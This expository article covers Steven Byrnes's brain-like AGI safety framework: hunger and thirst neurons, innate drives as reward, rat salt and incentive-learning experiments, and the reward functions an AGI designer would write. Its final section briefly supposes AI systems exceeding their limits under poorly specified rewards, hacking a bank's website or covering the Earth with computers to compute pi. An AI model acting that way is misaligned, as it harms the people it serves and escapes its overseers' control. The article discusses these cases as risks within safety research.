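# Hunger, thirst and other homeostatic drives as innate reward in Steven Byrnes's brain-like AGI safety framework

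## Hunger and thirst as parts of the brain's reward function

Hunger, thirst and the craving for salt are homeostatic drives, motivations that grow when the body runs short of something it needs and fade once it has enough. Physiologists study them as part of homeostasis, the regulation of quantities such as body water and stored energy within a range that keeps an animal alive. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, treats them as parts of the brain's reward function, the rule that determines what counts as good or bad for a learning system. He argues that anyone who builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the whole range of human intellectual abilities) on the brain's principles will also have to write such a rule, and that nobody yet knows how to write a safe one.

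Byrnes made this case in "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", a series of fifteen posts published in 2022 and last revised in January 2026. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announced the revision, he said the series aims to bring readers with no prior knowledge up to the field's unsolved problems. Posts 2 to 7 cover neuroscience, and the later posts apply it to AI. He connects the two with the claim that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that no programmer has yet invented.

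In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, a reward function scores the results, and the program adjusts itself to earn higher scores. The designer writes the reward function, which for a chess program can be as simple as one point for a win and nothing for a loss. But a chess player has to judge positions long before the game ends, so many chess programs also learn a value function from experience. This function estimates how much reward is likely to follow from a given position or plan, and it may be wrong. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program also learns how its world works and uses that knowledge to plan.

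Byrnes's usual examples of what the brain's reward function includes are that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good. He calls each such component an innate drive, also known in the literature as a "primary reward". Wanting to get out of debt is not an innate drive because it depends on learned concepts, though he believes it ultimately comes from innate drives.

### Two subsystems

In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. He puts the first group, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, at more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. Early in life these regions produce useless output, perhaps a twitch, and they improve only as experience adjusts their billions or trillions of connections. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus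 and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, whose circuits the genome specifies.

The name "steering" comes from the question of why human and squirrel cortexes, which run roughly similar learning algorithms, each learn what suits their own animal. Byrnes attributes most of the difference to the signals that the Steering Subsystem sends to the cortex. In an example he admits is oversimplified, a squirrel's brainstem might issue reward for burying nuts in autumn, and a human's for gaining social status. Similarly, one machine-learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on the reward it receives.

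Byrnes describes the contents of the Steering Subsystem with a programmer's term, "business logic", which means code that implements a particular real-world requirement. His invented example is tax software that attaches two extra forms to any file from California or Texas. That rule can't be derived from a general principle, so somebody has to write it in. Genomes need similar rules. In one of his examples, an undernourished animal should produce a hunger sensation, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce fertility and growth, and become less sensitive to pain.

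Only one item in that routine is a reward. The hunger sensation gives the cortex information it can use in planning, and the changes to fertility and growth require no learning. The reward makes finding food count for more, but the Learning Subsystem has to discover how to find it in a particular forest or city.

The Steering Subsystem also needs its own senses. The genome cannot wire a response to the cortical neurons that represent nutritious food, because which neurons do so depends on what the individual learns. Byrnes therefore does not consider the brain's two sets of sensory systems redundant. Taste signals, for example, go both to the gustatory cortex, which learns, and to the medulla, at the bottom of the brainstem, where a gustatory nucleus can trigger innate reactions.

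### The NPY/AgRP neurons

The rule for the undernourished animal has a physical counterpart in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus. Some cells there are called NPY/AgRP neurons after the two signalling molecules they release, neuropeptide Y and agouti-related protein. Animals eat more when experimenters stimulate these neurons, so obesity researchers have studied them closely.

Byrnes describes these neurons' connections in a commentary on *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series on psychology by the bloggers SlimeMoldTimeMold. When a mouse has gone a day without food, its empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which excites the neurons. Peptide YY, released by a full gut, and leptin, released by fat cells, inhibit them. Ghrelin and peptide YY reflect the last meal, while leptin reflects the size of the fat reserves. In the fasted mouse, ghrelin is high and the other two are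 low, so the neurons fire more.

Their output goes to several places. Through parts of the brainstem, they raise tolerance of pain, since an animal close to starvation gains more from eating than from nursing a wound. They also reduce the amount of fuel the body burns for warmth, which saves energy at the risk of mild hypothermia. Byrnes thinks that they also act indirectly on the conscious feeling of hunger and on motivation systems "that make hunger seem bad and eating seem good". He is less sure how these two effects are wired, but suggests that both may run through the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem. It would pass signals to the insular cortex for the feeling and to the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine, for the motivation. He marks both routes with a "maybe", so the link to motivation, which matters most for a theory of reward, is among the least certain in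 his diagram.

Some evidence from mice links the neurons to the feeling of hunger. *Hypothalamic control of interoceptive hunger* implicates them in a hunger-like internal state that directs animals toward food with calories. Manipulating circuits in the neighbouring lateral hypothalamus did not produce that state in well-fed mice, although those circuits also affect eating.

### How the hunger neurons teach

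A reward function could get a mouse to eat by making hunger a penalty that food removes, or by making food more rewarding when the mouse is hungry. A hungry mouse would eat under either scheme, but an experimenter can distinguish them by switching the hunger neurons on or off directly. If the neurons deliver a penalty, the mouse should dislike their activity and come to favour whatever quiets them.

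In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley and colleagues (2015) found that mice avoided activation of the AgRP neurons. When the researchers inhibited the neurons, the mice came to prefer the flavours and places that had accompanied the inhibition. Calcium imaging, which tracks the activity of cells deep in the brain, showed that the neurons' activity fell rapidly in response to food cues. The researchers concluded that the animals learn what to approach from the fall in an unpleasant signal.

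The neurons go quiet within seconds of the sight or smell of food, often before the mouse has taken a bite, which is odd if they exist to measure an energy deficit. Janet Berrios and colleagues in Bradford Lowell's laboratory at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston investigated the purpose of this early drop in a 2021 *Nature* study. Its abstract, which Neuroscience News printed with *How Hunger Boosts Learning About Food in Mice*, distinguishes three timescales. Food cues quiet the neurons quickly but briefly, nutrients in the gut do so more slowly and for longer, and restored energy balance does so most slowly and lastingly. If the mouse sees food but gets none, the activity soon rebounds.

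Berrios and her colleagues traced the fast effect to a chain of cells that runs from the lateral hypothalamus through the dorsomedial hypothalamus to the AgRP neurons. They taught mice that a light meant access to food, and they interfered with the chain so that cues quieted the hunger neurons much less. The mice then had great difficulty learning a task in which a cue signalled that they could go and get food, but they learned an identical task for water normally. This comparison makes the result persuasive, since damage to eyesight, movement or learning in general would have impaired both. In an interview for the hospital's own account, Mitchell (2021), *Researchers Discover How Hunger Boosts Learning About Food in Mice*, Lowell concluded more broadly that animals eat and drink because they have learned that doing so reduces the activity of these neurons and the bad feelings that go with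 it.

Chen, Lin and colleagues in San Francisco had already reached nearly the opposite view in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016). They too asked how neurons can drive eating if they fall silent when the meal begins. They used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons fire in response to light, on mice that had eaten as much as they liked. They stimulated the AgRP neurons with no food present, stopped, and only then offered food. One minute of stimulation raised intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Intake rose with longer stimulation, levelling off at about 30 minutes, and after an hour of stimulation the mice ate close to what they would after an overnight fast. Waiting 30 minutes between the stimulation and the food reduced the effect only modestly. The mice would also work for food after the stimulation ended, pressing a lever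 an average of 223 times for pellets, compared with 28 times for a dummy lever.

A penalty that ended before the food arrived should leave little reason to eat. Chen and colleagues concluded that AgRP neurons leave behind a lasting increase in how rewarding food is. They also reported that the neurons' activity is itself positively reinforcing, which is hard to reconcile with the avoidance that Betley and colleagues saw. The later paper *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* traced the lasting effect to neuropeptide Y. Mice without neuropeptide Y did not show the robust delayed eating seen in other mice. In those other mice, the hunger signal took about four minutes to build up and about 47 minutes to decay.

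Later experiments have not settled the matter. Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, found that briefly silencing the neurons helps mice learn where to find food, as Betley and colleagues would predict. Yet *AgRP neuron activity promotes associations between sensory and nutritive signals* reports that, to the experimenters' surprise, steady activity in the neurons while mice ate strengthened their learning of which flavours come with nutrients. A review, *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, suggests how both results could be true. In its account, the active neurons inhibit the dopamine system until the animal detects a food cue. The cue then silences the neurons, and the dopamine system, no longer inhibited, releases a large burst of dopamine that raises the cue's value.

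Byrnes's description, in which hunger seems bad and eating seems good, fits both mechanisms. His argument needs only that an innate circuit changes the reward for food according to the state of the body. The experiments support this, but they don't settle the sign or timing of the signal, and those details would matter to anyone who wanted to copy it. A penalty for hunger gives an animal a reason to silence the neurons by any means available, while a bonus for eating gives it a reason to eat, and perhaps even to get hungry first.

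Byrnes sets a high standard of evidence for calling a circuit innate. If people who lack iodine turned out to prefer iodised salt, they might have an innate iodine drive, or they might have slowly learned to associate the salt with feeling better later. He accepts hunger as an innate drive because research on these neurons explains it at the level of cells. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, every mouse ate heavily in its first trial of stimulation, so the mice did not have to learn how to respond to the light. However, they had all been hungry and eaten chow before.

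### Thirst

The neurons for thirst are in another part of the forebrain, the lamina terminalis. Two of its structures, including the subfornical organ, lack a blood-brain barrier, so they can sense the body's water balance directly. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* summarises earlier findings on one group of excitatory neurons in the subfornical organ: they become active in thirst, animals do not drink normally without them, and stimulating them is enough to cause drinking. In the co-stimulation experiments that Chen and colleagues re-analysed, mice that did not need water licked a spout about 508 times under stimulation and 3 times without it.

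Drinking quiets these neurons within about a minute, well before the swallowed water can restore the blood's fluid balance. Hunger neurons also quiet before the body's deficit is corrected. But the after-effects of stimulating the two kinds of neurons differ. When Chen and colleagues stimulated the thirst neurons of four mice for an hour and stopped before offering water, the mice drank no more than usual.

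Thirst is a clearer case than hunger of a drive that works by being unpleasant, because it has no lasting bonus. Betley and colleagues found that mice learned to avoid what accompanied activation of thirst neurons, just as they did with hunger neurons. A Stanford group led by William Allen and Liqun Luo reached a similar conclusion in *Science*. Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* describes the cells they studied as making life unpleasant for an animal that is short of water. It presents the work as support for drive reduction, a roughly seventy-year-old theory that animals act to relieve their needs.

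### Disputes over the framework

SlimeMoldTimeMold would accept most of this physiology but reject the conclusion that the brain has a reward function. In their theory, the brain is a collection of "governors", one for each need, which compete to control behaviour by voting directly on what to do. They argue, among other things, that nothing is always rewarding, since the first donut after a long day is pleasant but the tenth is punishing. Byrnes replies that reward is a signal in the brain, not a property of donuts. A reward function can take the state of the body as an input, so eating while hungry and eating while full get different rewards.

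This answers the objection, but shows only that the idea is coherent. As evidence that the brain does work this way, Byrnes cites cases that a governor theory seems poorly suited to explain. People sometimes skip a drink now to avoid needing a toilet later, when the governor for urination should have nothing to vote on. They also know many things, such as how to spell, that serve no particular need. A governor theory that allowed forecasting could probably explain the toilet case. The Lowell laboratory's experiment is better evidence that a drop in a need signal trains behaviour, but it doesn't rule out governors, because disrupting the circuit affected learning about food and not learning about water. Separate teaching signals for separate needs would give the same result as one reward function with several terms.

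Other critics accept the role of reward but dispute that the cortex starts out blank. Byrnes names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialised modules into it, and researchers who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex arrives already partly trained. He counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly on his side, along with George Ellis and Mark Solms, who draw the boundary of the blank region slightly differently. Hunger could be an innate reward whichever side is right, but the dispute affects Byrnes's stronger claim that every human motive, including compassion and curiosity, ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem. Jeff Hawkins, who divides the brain much as Byrnes does, writes as though the cortex could aspire to a better future while an "old brain" pulls it back toward appetites. Byrnes finds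 this inconsistent, because Hawkins also says that the cortex has no goals of its own. He draws a comparison with MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement. If its reward function always returned zero, it would act at random forever and never begin to pursue justice.

The talk of an old brain recalls the triune brain, a theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. It held that evolution started with a reptilian core, then added a limbic system around it and finally a neocortex on top. Neuroscientists have since discarded the theory. Byrnes calls it rubbish and concedes that his own scheme looks like it, but he replies that his scheme doesn't require the layers to have evolved in turn. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three parts, and he thinks that they had a simple learning system directed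 by a simple steering system. Both systems have grown since, the learning system more conspicuously in clever animals. The telencephalon, which overlaps heavily with his Learning Subsystem, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. This answers the evolutionary objection, but other evidence is needed to show that the telencephalon starts out blank.

In the revised series, Byrnes stresses that plasticity, the capacity of brain tissue to change durably, also occurs outside the learning algorithms, much as a video game tracks a player's health without learning anything. A circuit that the genome specifies can still store a quantity and change with experience, so calling it "hardwired" is a first approximation.

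A later argument for the division is based on the variety of cells. A learning algorithm can use a few kinds of neuron repeated across a large sheet of tissue, whereas a long list of unrelated rules needs many distinct populations, each with its own inputs and outputs. The hypothalamus looks like the list of rules. Its arcuate nucleus alone holds at least a dozen populations, with functions ranging from appetite to growth hormone, and the whole-brain mouse cell atlases published in 2023 list far more types of neuron in the hypothalamus and brainstem than in the cortex. This is what one would expect from Byrnes's picture, though variety alone cannot show that the cortex begins with no knowledge.

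All of this fits into the human hypothalamus, which has a volume of about four cubic centimetres, or 0.3% of the adult brain. Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that reasonably complete pseudocode for it (an outline of a program in half-plain language) would run to a few thousand lines. Writing that pseudocode would be hard. The hunger neurons are among the most closely studied cells in the region, yet after two decades of work researchers have not yet settled whether their activity is a punishment.

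## How innate drives turn into learned wants and plans

Byrnes uses the desire for prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake of sponge, cream and marzipan, to show how innate drives lead to goals that could not have evolved directly. No genome contains a rule about this cake, yet a person can want a slice enough to order one for next week. Byrnes chose this example because the innate circuits behind it are unusually easy to identify. He thinks nobody knows which circuits are behind other motives, such as the urge to do a silly dance in front of a mirror.

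### From the first bite to the order

Before the first bite, the eater's cortex has already built a model of the world, mostly by predicting upcoming sensory input. The input that follows shows whether each prediction was right, so this learning doesn't depend on reward. The model includes cakes, forks and bakeries, and it can represent plans as well as the present scene.

The brain also has what Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds of learned predictors that he places mainly in the striatum and neighbouring regions. Each takes the current thought as input and predicts one thing, such as salivation, a salty taste or a racing heart. The most important one predicts valence, Byrnes's term for the signal that makes a thought attractive or unattractive, so the brain keeps or drops it. This predictor corresponds to the value function in reinforcement learning.

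When the cake reaches the tongue, the brainstem gets its own copy of the taste signal. Innate circuits there combine it with information about the state of the body and trigger salivation, hormones, a change in heart rate and positive valence. The Thought Assessors had predicted a milder reaction, so the Steering Subsystem sends them a correction and they adjust. They learn only from what the brainstem does, even if the eater already believed the cake would be delicious. The brain now has a learned rule about a concept, in addition to its innate rule about certain tastes. Whenever the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" becomes active in the cortex, the Thought Assessors predict a stronger reaction than before.

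Earlier thoughts gain value through temporal-difference learning, in which a predictor learns from its own next prediction as well as from the final outcome. An idle thought about something often comes just before brainstorming how to get it, which often comes before a workable plan. According to Byrnes, the predictors learn this general pattern early in life. Once the cake seems good, the thoughts that lead toward it also seem good, and those closest to eating it seem best. Valence therefore rises with each step from daydream to plan to decision, and going back a step lowers it. Thoughts with higher valence tend to persist, so the person ends up phoning the bakery.

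Byrnes admits he has no rigorous model of this last part, and he rewrote it in January 2026 after a reader, Eli Tyre, objected. Tyre pointed out that vividly imagining a mouthful of the cake probably activates the concept of eating it far more than looking up a cash machine does, even though getting cash to buy eggs and milk for baking is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes now calls his earlier version dubious. He replied that some signals in the cortex must differ between workable plans and fantasies, since people can tell them apart by introspection, and that the valence predictor learns to use those signals. Fantasies keep some value because they sometimes lead to plans. This answers the objection, but the account now depends on a signal that nobody has identified.

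Byrnes also considers someone who orders the cake while feeling sick. The valence predictor assigns the phone call a high valence, but another Thought Assessor weakly predicts that the call will lead to eating. The Steering Subsystem combines that prediction with the present nausea and responds with negative valence, so the call feels unpleasant even though the nausea will be gone by next week. The person may order anyway because the learned valence is strong enough to outweigh this response. Or they may order because they think of themselves as someone with good foresight, which is a separate thought that also appeals to them.

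### The rats that suddenly wanted salt

Animal experiments can provide better evidence than introspection about cake, because experimenters can change a rat's bodily state and watch whether its learned wants change too. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught twelve rats to dread a metal lever. Each time the lever slid out of the wall, accompanied by a sound, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

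The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of severe sodium loss, which these rats had never experienced. They presented the levers again, this time without any solution. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day, even though the strong salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the third lever. Once their sodium had recovered, the salt lever lost some of its new appeal, although they had not tasted the solution again.

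A value function that only summarises past rewards cannot produce this result, because everything in the lever's past was bad. Robinson and Berridge explain it with a formula from earlier work in Berridge's group:

Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ + log κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Ṽ is how attractive the cue is now, r is what the animal has learned about it, and γ discounts events further in the future. The factor κ (kappa) represents the current state of the brain's motivation circuits. If that state is the same as during training, κ is 1, its logarithm is zero and the learned value is unchanged. Salt deprivation raises κ, and a large enough rise turns a negative value positive. However, a general boost to motivation would not be specific to one lever, so the researchers add that the rats must have kept a memory of the salty sensation, separate from the memory of how unpleasant it was.

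*Reward Bases*, a 2024 modelling paper, reproduces the same reversal differently. Its learner keeps a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by the body's current needs, so a change in need immediately changes the total. Byrnes's explanation is broadly similar, but a second group of experiments complicates it.

### The thirsty rats that did not want sugar-water

In the late 1980s Anthony Dickinson and a colleague named Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar-water and the other for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain. The rats favoured the action that had earned sugar-water only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. Otherwise, they favoured neither action. An animal has to learn by direct experience what a reward is worth in a given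 bodily state, a process Dickinson's group called incentive learning. Byrnes takes his description of the experiment from a later review by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine.

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, tested the same idea by reducing thirst. They trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavoured drink, then let half of them drink all the water they liked before a test in which the lever delivered nothing. Among these sated rats, those that had once tried the drink while sated pressed 40% as often as in their last training session. Those that had tried it only while thirsty pressed 107% as often, as though the drink had lost none of its value. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, both sated groups pressed less, relative to their own training, than the rats that were still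 thirsty. The drink was worth less to both sated groups, but the rats that had tried it only while thirsty had to taste it while sated to learn this.

In a further experiment, each of 36 rats earned one drink by pressing the lever and another by pulling the chain. The sated rats cut back on the action that had earned whichever drink they had previously tried while sated. A general loss of interest in the cage could not explain this selective change. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found the same for food in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Reducing rats' hunger had no detectable effect on their lever pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry.

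### Two routes from body to behaviour

The salt rats acted as if they knew how to meet an unfamiliar need, while the thirsty rats did not recognise that a familiar drink would meet a familiar need. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes (2024) argues that a change in the body can affect behaviour by two routes.

In the first case, the learned prediction changes. Drinking sugar-water while thirsty trains a rat's valence predictor on that combination. The rat later learns that the lever brings sugar-water. When it is thirsty again and thinks of pressing the lever, the predictor receives both the feeling of thirst and the idea of the drink, and it rates the plan highly. The Steering Subsystem accepts that estimate, and the rat presses the lever. Without the earlier experience, the predictor would not have learned to take thirst into account.

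In the second, the prediction stays the same and the innate circuit responds to it differently. When the rat sees the salt lever, a Thought Assessor predicts salt, whatever the state of the rat's body. The prediction contributes to disgust if the rat has enough sodium, but if the rat lacks sodium, an innate circuit responds to the prediction with positive valence. The rat wants the salt even the first time this happens. Byrnes finds it unsurprising that evolution would build in such a rule, since a lack of salt can kill. The nauseous customer's reluctance works the same way, except that the prediction is of eating rather than of salt.

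The second route could in principle have helped the thirsty rats too, since they presumably have an innate circuit that makes drinking good when they are thirsty, and they expected sugar-water from the lever. But that expectation was in the Learning Subsystem, and Byrnes infers that when the rats looked at the lever, the Learning Subsystem sent no prediction of drinking to the Steering Subsystem, where the innate circuit is.

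### Why delay might matter

Byrnes attributes the missing prediction to delay. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the squirt came the instant it withdrew. But a rat that pressed the lever for sugar-water had to walk to a food tray, push open its flap and start drinking. Byrnes proposes that bodily predictions, such as those of salt, salivation or nausea, fade very quickly as an outcome becomes more distant or indirect, while predictions of valence fade much more slowly. He connects this with anatomy, estimating that the valence predictor takes up perhaps 20% of a rodent's extended striatum, while each bodily predictor takes up a tiny fraction of one percent.

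The best evidence comes from a 1992 observation by Balleine. He trained rats to press a lever for food when they were hungry, then tested them when they were full. Those that had never eaten the food while full kept pressing but seldom opened the flap to collect it. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. In the same session, then, the rats adjusted the last step to their current hunger but not the earlier one. The smell of food behind the flap might explain this difference, but according to Byrnes, a more systematic experiment in 1995 confirmed that incentive learning matters more for distant consequences than for nearly immediate ones.

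Dickinson also described a holiday in Sicily when he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine in the evening and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified this case. After the gagging, the idea of watermelon would probably have made Dickinson feel sick, so at least in humans some bodily predictions seem to reach further than Byrnes had allowed. He suggested that the brain may have several nausea predictors, some of which respond to imagination, and that one set may train another.

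Another salt experiment fits Byrnes's account well, though it looks at first like a counterexample. In 1983 Dickinson and a colleague gave rats access to saltwater and plain water through separate doors. A lever opened the saltwater door for some rats and the plain-water door for others, and the other door opened by itself. Once the rats lacked salt, they pressed the disconnected lever more, without needing incentive learning, although the saltwater had been several steps away from the lever. But rats whose lever had only ever brought plain water pressed it as often as the others did. Byrnes concludes that the cage had become a cue for salt, and that the resulting surge of motivation led the rats to do whatever came to mind, which was often pressing the lever. He devised this explanation after seeing the result.

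In *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine instead distinguish two processes. A cue associated with a reward motivates an animal according to its current needs, even if the animal has never experienced the reward in that state. But the animal has to learn the value of an action's result separately in each state. On this view, the salt rats were responding to a cue and the thirsty rats were choosing an action. Byrnes does not believe the rat's brain makes this distinction, since a plan to press a lever is a thought, and a Thought Assessor can respond to it like any other. The flap result mildly favours his view, because opening a flap is an action, like pressing a lever. But the flap is also a cue right next to the food, so the result isn't decisive. An experimenter could test between the theories by varying the delay while keeping the type of task the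 same. The lever result is also a problem for *Reward Bases*, because if the rats had stored a separate water value for the lever, thirst should have made them favour it without further experience.

Byrnes acknowledges that much remains uncertain. The salt rats may once have eaten slightly salty feed while slightly short of salt, in which case they might have generalised by the first route. This is not his main guess, but something similar has already happened with sugar-water. Thirsty rats in another laboratory favoured a more dilute solution without any special experience, and Dickinson and Balleine replicated the result. They suggested that weak sugar-water tastes much like plain water, which every rat has drunk when thirsty. Byrnes considers such experiments a much worse way to learn how the brain works than tracing or stimulating neurons. The case for an innate salt rule is therefore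 good, but there is weaker support for the claim that delay explains the difference between the experiments.

### What Byrnes withdrew

Byrnes first wrote about the salt rats in 2020, in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*. He now marks that post as deprecated, with "some kernels of truth but also lots of mistakes and confusions", and refers readers to the 2024 article. The idea he kept is that a learned predictor detects when the cortex expects salt and passes that information to an innate circuit. This was his favourite of the three hypotheses he offered in 2020.

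In 2022, Byrnes made his largest correction, to the 2020 post's claim that the rats nibbled the lever as a foresighted plan to get salt. The lever never controlled the salt, so nibbling it could not get them any. Byrnes now thinks that when the brainstem receives a prediction of something very good, it strengthens whatever the animal is thinking about then. In nature, that thought would usually be about the cause of the good thing. In the experiment, the rat happened to be attending to the lever, which led it to approach and nibble it. The experiment is therefore evidence that an innate drive can suddenly make a learned cue attractive, but it provides little evidence about planning.

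He also moved the predictor's likely location from the amygdala to a circuit that includes the anterior insula and the ventral striatum. He acknowledged that he had not known about incentive learning, whose results seem to contradict a simple reading of the post. Because of that literature, he revised the cake example in July 2024 to make valence the main influence on long-term planning. Byrnes says Dickinson "devastatingly" criticised an early draft of the 2024 article, which had a somewhat different thesis.

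### Are plans learned from other people?

The rat experiments cover a few seconds, while the cake order covers a week. Elias Schmied, in an essay written in 2023 and published in 2026, argues that what looks like long-term planning in humans is actually a collection of separate habits picked up from other people. On his reading of the cake example, Byrnes has learned from others that one can order food in advance, and thinking about cake triggers that habit. Schmied enjoys cake too, but he says it has never occurred to him to order food a week ahead.

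Schmied's main argument is about learning. He asks how the brain could connect the reward with the phone call if the cake arrives a week later. In Byrnes's account, the cortex can learn from conversation or observation that bakeries deliver cakes. The thought of ordering then activates the idea of eating, which already has positive valence, so the brain does not have to trace the reward back a week to the call. Schmied could accept this and still ask why the brain retained the fact about bakeries. He thinks that people absorb such facts mainly because knowing them fits who they want to be. His example is the capital of the Congo, which he has heard many times and can't recall because he never cared enough to absorb it.

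Readers challenged Schmied with examples. One said a person locked in a room with a deck of cards and the rules of solitaire would surely improve alone. Schmied agreed, because the feedback is quick, but said anything with slower feedback is intractable to learn. Another suggested that chess players get the idea of looking ahead from others but refine it by playing. A third described getting a British visa, which meant comparing routes, asking a supervisor to fix a graduation date, estimating the odds from earlier applications and writing for officials who mark by a rubric. Schmied replied that someone becomes this kind of planner by wanting to be diligent and capable. That may explain where the parts of the plan came from, but not how the applicant combined them into a sequence nobody had demonstrated.

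Animals can also combine facts without being taught. In a 1960 experiment that Byrnes mentions, rats walked down a hallway to an empty box. The experimenters later put them directly in that box when it was full of food. The next time the rats were in the hallway, they ran. No one had rewarded them for running, and they had no other rat to copy. Schmied can accept this result because he allows that brains handle their immediate surroundings well. But the basic operation in Byrnes's account is connecting a known path to a newly valuable destination, and the experiment shows that this does not require culture.

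Byrnes does not appear to have replied to the essay. The revisions to the cake example concern valence and the difference between plans and fantasies, and have little to do with social learning, though Schmied suggests they may mean Byrnes has come closer to his view. Their views do overlap elsewhere. Byrnes counts social instincts among the innate drives and thinks that, like hunger, they can directly create new desires, including the desire to imitate. His nauseous customer may even place the order because they want to be a sensible person, the kind of motive Schmied has in mind. Schmied concedes that people can imagine a dream job, feel drawn to it and work backwards to a plan.

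Schmied and Byrnes still disagree about where the ability to plan comes from. Schmied guesses that an animal as clever as a human, but with weaker innate social rewards, would meet its immediate needs expertly and never develop general planning. On Byrnes's account, such an animal should still be able to plan for next week's food if it could learn enough about the world by itself.

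## What reward function an AGI designer would have to write

In Byrnes's analogy, the programmer of a brain-like AGI takes the place of evolution. The source code corresponds to the genome, the reward function in it to the innate drives, and training to one lifetime of learning. The programmer can put anything in the reward function, but the AGI's desires form later, as it learns, just as a person can learn to want to visit a bakery even though the genome has no rule about bakeries.

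Programmers usually choose a system's training environment as well as its reward function. But a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, so they would choose only its early, or "childhood", environment. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes compares them to parents whose grown children move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. He suggests that designers mostly forget about the childhood environment and ask what the reward function would lead to after years in the real world.

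### Evolution as designer or as training process

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this way of describing evolution in a comment on Byrnes's 2020 post about the salt-starved rats. Byrnes had written that the genome was "trying" to give rats the goal of eating salt when they lacked it, and that it had succeeded. Yudkowsky called this technically false. In his view, evolution was the training process, and it selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an animal's success in passing on its genes. The rats ended up with a mass of complicated machinery, part of which makes salt attractive when the body is short of it, but no concept of fitness. People find this natural because they share the machinery, but it would be a bizarre result for a programmer who had trained the rats to maximise fitness.

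Byrnes replied that he expects a different kind of AGI project, in which programmers write the learning algorithm themselves, as they did for the Go program AlphaGo, and then write a reward function to direct it. Yudkowsky's picture fits a project that searches blindly through possible minds and keeps those that score best. Both descriptions fit the rat, so the dispute is about how people will build AGI. Part of Yudkowsky's point holds in either case, because a goal that is simple to state may still be hard to install in a brain-like system. As another reader noted, humans would probably have spread more of their genes if they had directly wanted to, yet that desire never evolved.

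### Three categories of drive

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the drives a designer could choose from into three categories. Category A contains whatever an AGI needs to become intelligent at all. His main candidate is curiosity, which seems essential to good performance in machine learning. Curiosity alone might lead an AGI to study the shapes of clouds forever, so he suggests adding a drive to pay attention to human speech and activity. He thinks programmers could switch curiosity off once the AGI had learned that new information helps with its other goals. Leaving it on would be dangerous, since an AGI curious enough about the digits of pi might cover the Earth with computers to calculate them.

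Category B is everything else in the human Steering Subsystem, including hunger, pain, disgust, awe and the social instincts. Byrnes argues that general intelligence doesn't require the social instincts, because high-functioning sociopaths can master science and carry out elaborate plans. They can answer questions about what is honourable, but the answers don't motivate them. This is good evidence that an intelligent agent can lack compassion, but weaker evidence that intelligence needs no social instincts. Byrnes acknowledges that sociopaths have some, since they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. They also grow up among people with the usual instincts and learn from them. If Schmied is right that humans learn to plan by imitating others, some social drives may belong in category A.

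Category C covers any drive that a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects that a machine-learning researcher building such an AI would put the balance itself in the reward function. He thinks this reward function would work until the AI was clever enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website.

### Why developers might combine A with C

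Byrnes predicts that developers will by default combine category A with category C. He expects researchers to take the shortest route to AGI, copying the Learning Subsystem and adding the category A drives, because impressive results bring publications, jobs and grants. They don't need category B for this, and nobody knows how its circuits work, so they will leave it until later. Category C drives, by contrast, are easy to write and work well in weak systems.

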